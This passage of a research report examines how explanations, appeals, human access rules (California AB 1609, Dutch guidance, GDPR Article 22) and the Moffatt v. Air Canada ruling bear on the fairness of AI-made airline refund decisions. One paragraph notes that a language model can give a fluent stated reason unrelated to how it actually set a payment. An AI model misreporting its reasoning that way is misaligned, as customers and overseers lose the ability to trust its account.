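*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) measured fairness directly, in a hiring experiment with 3,068 American participants. Each participant read about a job candidate, a recommendation on whether to hire her, and in most cases an explanation. Some learned that an AI system had made the recommendation, and others that a human expert had. An airline could adapt the experiment's five kinds of explanation as follows (the airline versions are invented).

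| Explanation | What it contains | Airline version |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Results of an audit of the system | "Auditors found that our system follows the published policy in 98% of cases." |
| Sensitivity | How different facts would change the result | "If the funeral had been on the day you travelled, you would have received at least $200." |
| Case-based | A similar past case | "A passenger with the same delay received $50." |
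| Input-based | How much each factor counted | "The length of your delay counted most." |
| Demographic | Statistics about the people in the data | "Most passengers in our records were aged 30 to 60." |

Participants rated the AI less fair than the human expert, but the gap was very small (a correlation of about 0.07). Certification and sensitivity explanations made the AI seem fairer than no explanation did. Each had a coefficient of about 0.45, which means about 57% higher odds of a better rating if the statistical model takes its usual form. The paper concludes that certification, sensitivity and case-based explanations can narrow the gap with humans and may close it. Explanations did not significantly change how fair the human expert seemed.

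The exact sizes are doubtful because the coefficients are inconsistent. Certification and sensitivity explanations did equally well against no explanation, but their coefficients differed by 0.23 when the baseline was the demographic explanation.

Input-based explanations did not make the AI seem significantly fairer than no explanation, although a similar kind of explanation raised trust in Demirdag's studies. This may be because telling customers which facts the AI used doesn't show that it was right to use them. If the airline tells Ben that it ignored his loyalty status, he will better understand why he received $50 but may be less satisfied with it.

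The participants were also judging someone else's job application, and people who have just been refused something may be harder to win over. The paper cites a 2022 study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which explanations affected perceived fairness when the outcome was good but made almost no difference to it when the outcome was bad, although they helped people understand the decision in both cases. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants learned that an algorithm had passed or failed them on a qualification test, and they considered it fairer when they passed.

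An airline should therefore not expect a good explanation to reconcile many customers to a refusal. However, none of these experiments involved a refund, and customers can often check the facts in a refund case, whereas rejected job applicants usually can't. If the airline tells Ana that the funeral took place ten days after her flight, she will see the mistake at once. A sensitivity explanation is particularly useful because it also shows her what would change the result.

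The explanation also has to be true. A language model can write a fluent reason that had little to do with how it set the amount. If the stated reason for a $50 payment is the date, rerunning the case with the date corrected should produce a different payment.

### Whether an appeal needs real power

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises earlier procedural justice research suggesting that people consider a procedure fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the decision. An appeal can also make the outcome seem fairer and affect whether they accept it. People consider an appeal less fair when the original decider hears it, so Ana should get a different reviewer. Rerunning the same AI agent would probably seem no better to her than asking the same employee twice.

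An appeal process that doesn't work in practice can make things worse. The paper also describes a study by Myers West of people who had challenged social media companies' decisions about their posts. They complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no way to reach a person.

In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues tested explanation, appeal and human oversight together, using an invented loan application and 267 participants. Explanations raised informational justice, and the ability to contest the decision raised procedural justice. But as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes, there was no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. Martin and Waldman's surveys about companies likewise found no benefit from oversight. However, Kern and colleagues found in 2022 that oversight did make algorithmic decisions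 seem fairer, according to *Who Made That Decision and Why?*

Oversight may restore less of the customer's sense of fairness than an appeal does, because the customer takes no part in it. When an airline says that its staff monitor the software, Ana has to take its word for it. If she can appeal, she can send the notice again and point to the date.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues in 2019 comes closest to varying whether people can overturn an algorithm's decision. An algorithm divided goods among the members of each group. Explaining the division made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others, whereas letting the group change it afterwards made it seem fairer across the board. But the group members could change the division themselves. No airline would let a passenger set her own compensation, so the experiment doesn't show how much she would value a reviewer who could change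 it for her.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether being heard makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. They had 179 students do a task with a goal that someone else set. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, considered the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Those who spoke beforehand considered it fairer still.

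A reviewer with no power might improve perceived fairness somewhat, which gives companies a reason to hire people who only listen. But the effect may not hold for customers, because the students were not trying to recover money. A passenger may feel tricked after spending an hour on an appeal and then learning that the reviewer could never have changed the amount. An experiment on refunds would need to tell some customers that the reviewer could overturn the AI's decision and others that they could not.

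Even a reviewer with full authority may not use it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. Many called for human review, but few considered whether procedures designed to catch human errors would work for algorithms. An example in the paper is whether a reviewer could rely on the information the algorithm had used. If Ana's reviewer reads only the agent's summary of the notice, he will repeat the agent's mistake. He should open the notice himself, and preferably choose a band before seeing the agent's choice.

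A low success rate for appeals is hard to interpret. If reviewers change 5% of the decisions they see, the first decisions may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving nearly everything regardless of merit. An airline could test this by adding cases it knows were decided wrongly and counting how many the reviewers correct.

### What surveys say about reaching a person

Lawmakers who want to guarantee access to a person often cite surveys. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the subject, says of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them". It quotes a survey of 594 consumers by Ori Faran's company, which Faran described in Forbes. In that survey, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately.

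However, only 28% of that 81% would wait more than five minutes, and only 16% would wait 11 minutes or more. Those groups make up about 23% and 13% of everyone in the survey.

The committee also quotes a study by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating compared with live employees. Data for Progress does not say who paid for the study. The question was about phone systems, many of which are menus that can't interpret a request or issue a refund.

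The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond polled more than 10,000 people, and almost 90% disliked chatbots, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). Of those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question. The association campaigns for easy access to employees, so it has an interest in the result.

These figures show what people say they want when they don't have to wait for it, whereas a real passenger has to choose between an immediate answer and a place in a queue. Many respondents may also mind getting no help more than they mind dealing with software, in which case a chatbot that paid them correctly would satisfy them. Companies could learn more by showing customers the current waiting time, offering both options and recording which one they choose. None of the surveys asked whether a decision was fair.

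### California's right to a person

California's AB 1609 requires large companies to give customers access to a person. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). It doesn't cover services with a free version, credit-reporting agencies or most communications by hospitals.

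During business hours, a customer must be able to ask for a person with an ordinary request or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or
- give a specific time within one business day when a person will call or connect.

Once the customer has reached someone, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all the waits together to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Companies may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

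The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so Ana could not sue under it. A single late answer would not necessarily break the law, because a company acts in good faith if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

The law also excuses companies that can't comply because of an emergency, a computer outage or something else beyond their control. A storm or system failure that cancels hundreds of flights could therefore excuse an airline when its passengers most need to talk to a person. Airlines might also argue that the law can't apply to them, since federal law stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

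The law doesn't require the person the customer reaches to have any power over the remedy. It defines a customer service agent as a human employee, contractor or representative who provides direct customer service or support. If Ana gets through in ten minutes to a contractor who can only read the AI's decision back to her, the company appears to have complied.

Opponents had noticed this gap. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one able to resolve the issue (CalChamber, 2026). The final text doesn't directly settle this. Its one-hour limit includes time in "escalation queues", which suggests that legislators expected some customers to need a second person, but the text doesn't require that person to have any authority to pay.

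Supporters of AB 1609 were mainly concerned about customers who never reach a person. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) presents the bill as a remedy for endless hold times and "AI loops". Zbur, who wrote the bill, argued that automated systems often fail to understand complex or sensitive problems. *Customer service chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) adds that getting stuck in these systems can be especially harmful to people with urgent matters, such as disputed transactions and debts. The bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre employees and so has an interest in protecting their jobs.

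CalChamber objected that strict time limits would rush employees, making them less careful and sympathetic, and would raise costs that customers would end up paying. The limits could also prevent companies from handling urgent cases first. This objection has some merit, since the 15 minutes apply equally to a missed funeral and a question about seat selection. But a company can book an appointment for the seat question and put Ana through immediately.

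Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the time limits were too rigid and that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. It was responding to a March draft that required a connection within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten. The final law is much looser. Legislators also accepted some of the Chamber's later requests, such as using the account address to decide who counts as a Californian, but not its proposals for lower fines and a chance to correct a first violation without penalty.

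The Chamber also wanted the duty to apply only when a chatbot could not deal with the customer's concerns. California's 2025 food delivery law works roughly that way. Restaurant Dive reports that platforms can use automation for complaints but must promptly connect the customer with a person if it can't address the issue. Under such a rule, a company could claim that its chatbot had dealt with Ana's case by paying her $50. AB 1609 lets her ask for a person even if the company considers the case closed.

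### The Dutch regulators' draft guidance

In October 2025, two Dutch regulators, ACM (consumers and competition) and AP (data protection), called on organisations that use chatbots to always offer people the chance to speak with an employee (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, press release *AP and ACM*, 2025). They then prepared joint guidelines. ACM invited comments until 17 May 2026 and expected to finish the guidelines that autumn, but the regulators did not publish the draft until 30 November.

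The draft's five principles are that an organisation should make clear that a chatbot is a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, ensure its information is correct, provide effective contact with an employee when needed, and keep track of the risks. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) quotes the regulators' warning that problems can pile up for people in debt who don't get a clear answer about a bill or benefit.

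According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026), the regulators think it best to let customers choose between a chatbot and an employee at the start. A button in the chat for reaching an employee is an alternative, and the chatbot should hand the customer over after failing to understand a few times. Questions about illness, debt, death or divorce should go straight to a person. Employees don't have to be available day and night, but customers should get an answer within a reasonable time.

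If the airline followed this guidance, it would transfer Ana as soon as she mentioned the funeral. The forgiveness experiments, in which employees did better than chatbots after a loss of respect or status, give some indirect support for transferring emotional cases. A fixed list of subjects is also easier to apply than asking a model to judge how distressed someone is. The airline would have to set up its form so that ticking "missed funeral" brought in an employee before the AI agent chose an amount, not only when the award exceeded $250.

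The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators are taking comments until 11 January 2027. But it builds on existing rules, including a requirement that companies selling online give customers a phone number and email address before they sign a contract. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* reported that consumers had no general right at the European level to demand human contact across industries, and suggested that the planned Digital Fairness Act could create such a right.

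### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with her, if she has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises them. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

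A small goodwill payment probably falls below this threshold. Refusing one has no legal effect in the ordinary sense, because the customer had no right to it. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement. European data-protection authorities have advised companies to consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. It would be hard to argue that getting $50 instead of $100 meets these criteria.

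Some decisions about remedies are more serious. If software decides that extraordinary circumstances caused the cancellation in Prague, it denies the passenger €250 that she may be legally owed, and that refusal looks much more like a legal effect. A score that leads a shop to close a customer's account could keep her from shopping there for years. The effect can also depend on the person, so being refused $300 might significantly affect a passenger who needed it for rent.

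A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Under the authorities' guidance, a person with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. California left out this requirement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a retailer buys and follows almost every time could count as the decision, even if an employee formally refuses the refund.

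When Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The court ruled in 2025 that a company must explain understandably which personal data it used and how, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. So for most vouchers, European customers have no right to this explanation or to a human reviewer, although a company can offer either voluntarily.

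### When a chatbot promises a refund

A customer may have a claim if a chatbot misinforms her about a remedy. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He applied after his trip, but Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel.

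An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, and the airline offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, which he turned down. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal disagreed because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

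The coupon was a discretionary remedy that would have settled a legal claim worth more than three times as much. Reaching an employee didn't solve the problem either. The employee acknowledged what had gone wrong, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal to get his money.

Moffatt won because he had relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his tickets, so the ruling doesn't make every mistaken promise binding. Small-claims decisions like this one also don't bind other courts. If the airline's AI agent told Ana she would receive $300 and the airline then paid $50, she might not have lost anything by believing the agent. She would have a stronger case if the agent had said the airline would pay for a hotel and she had booked one.
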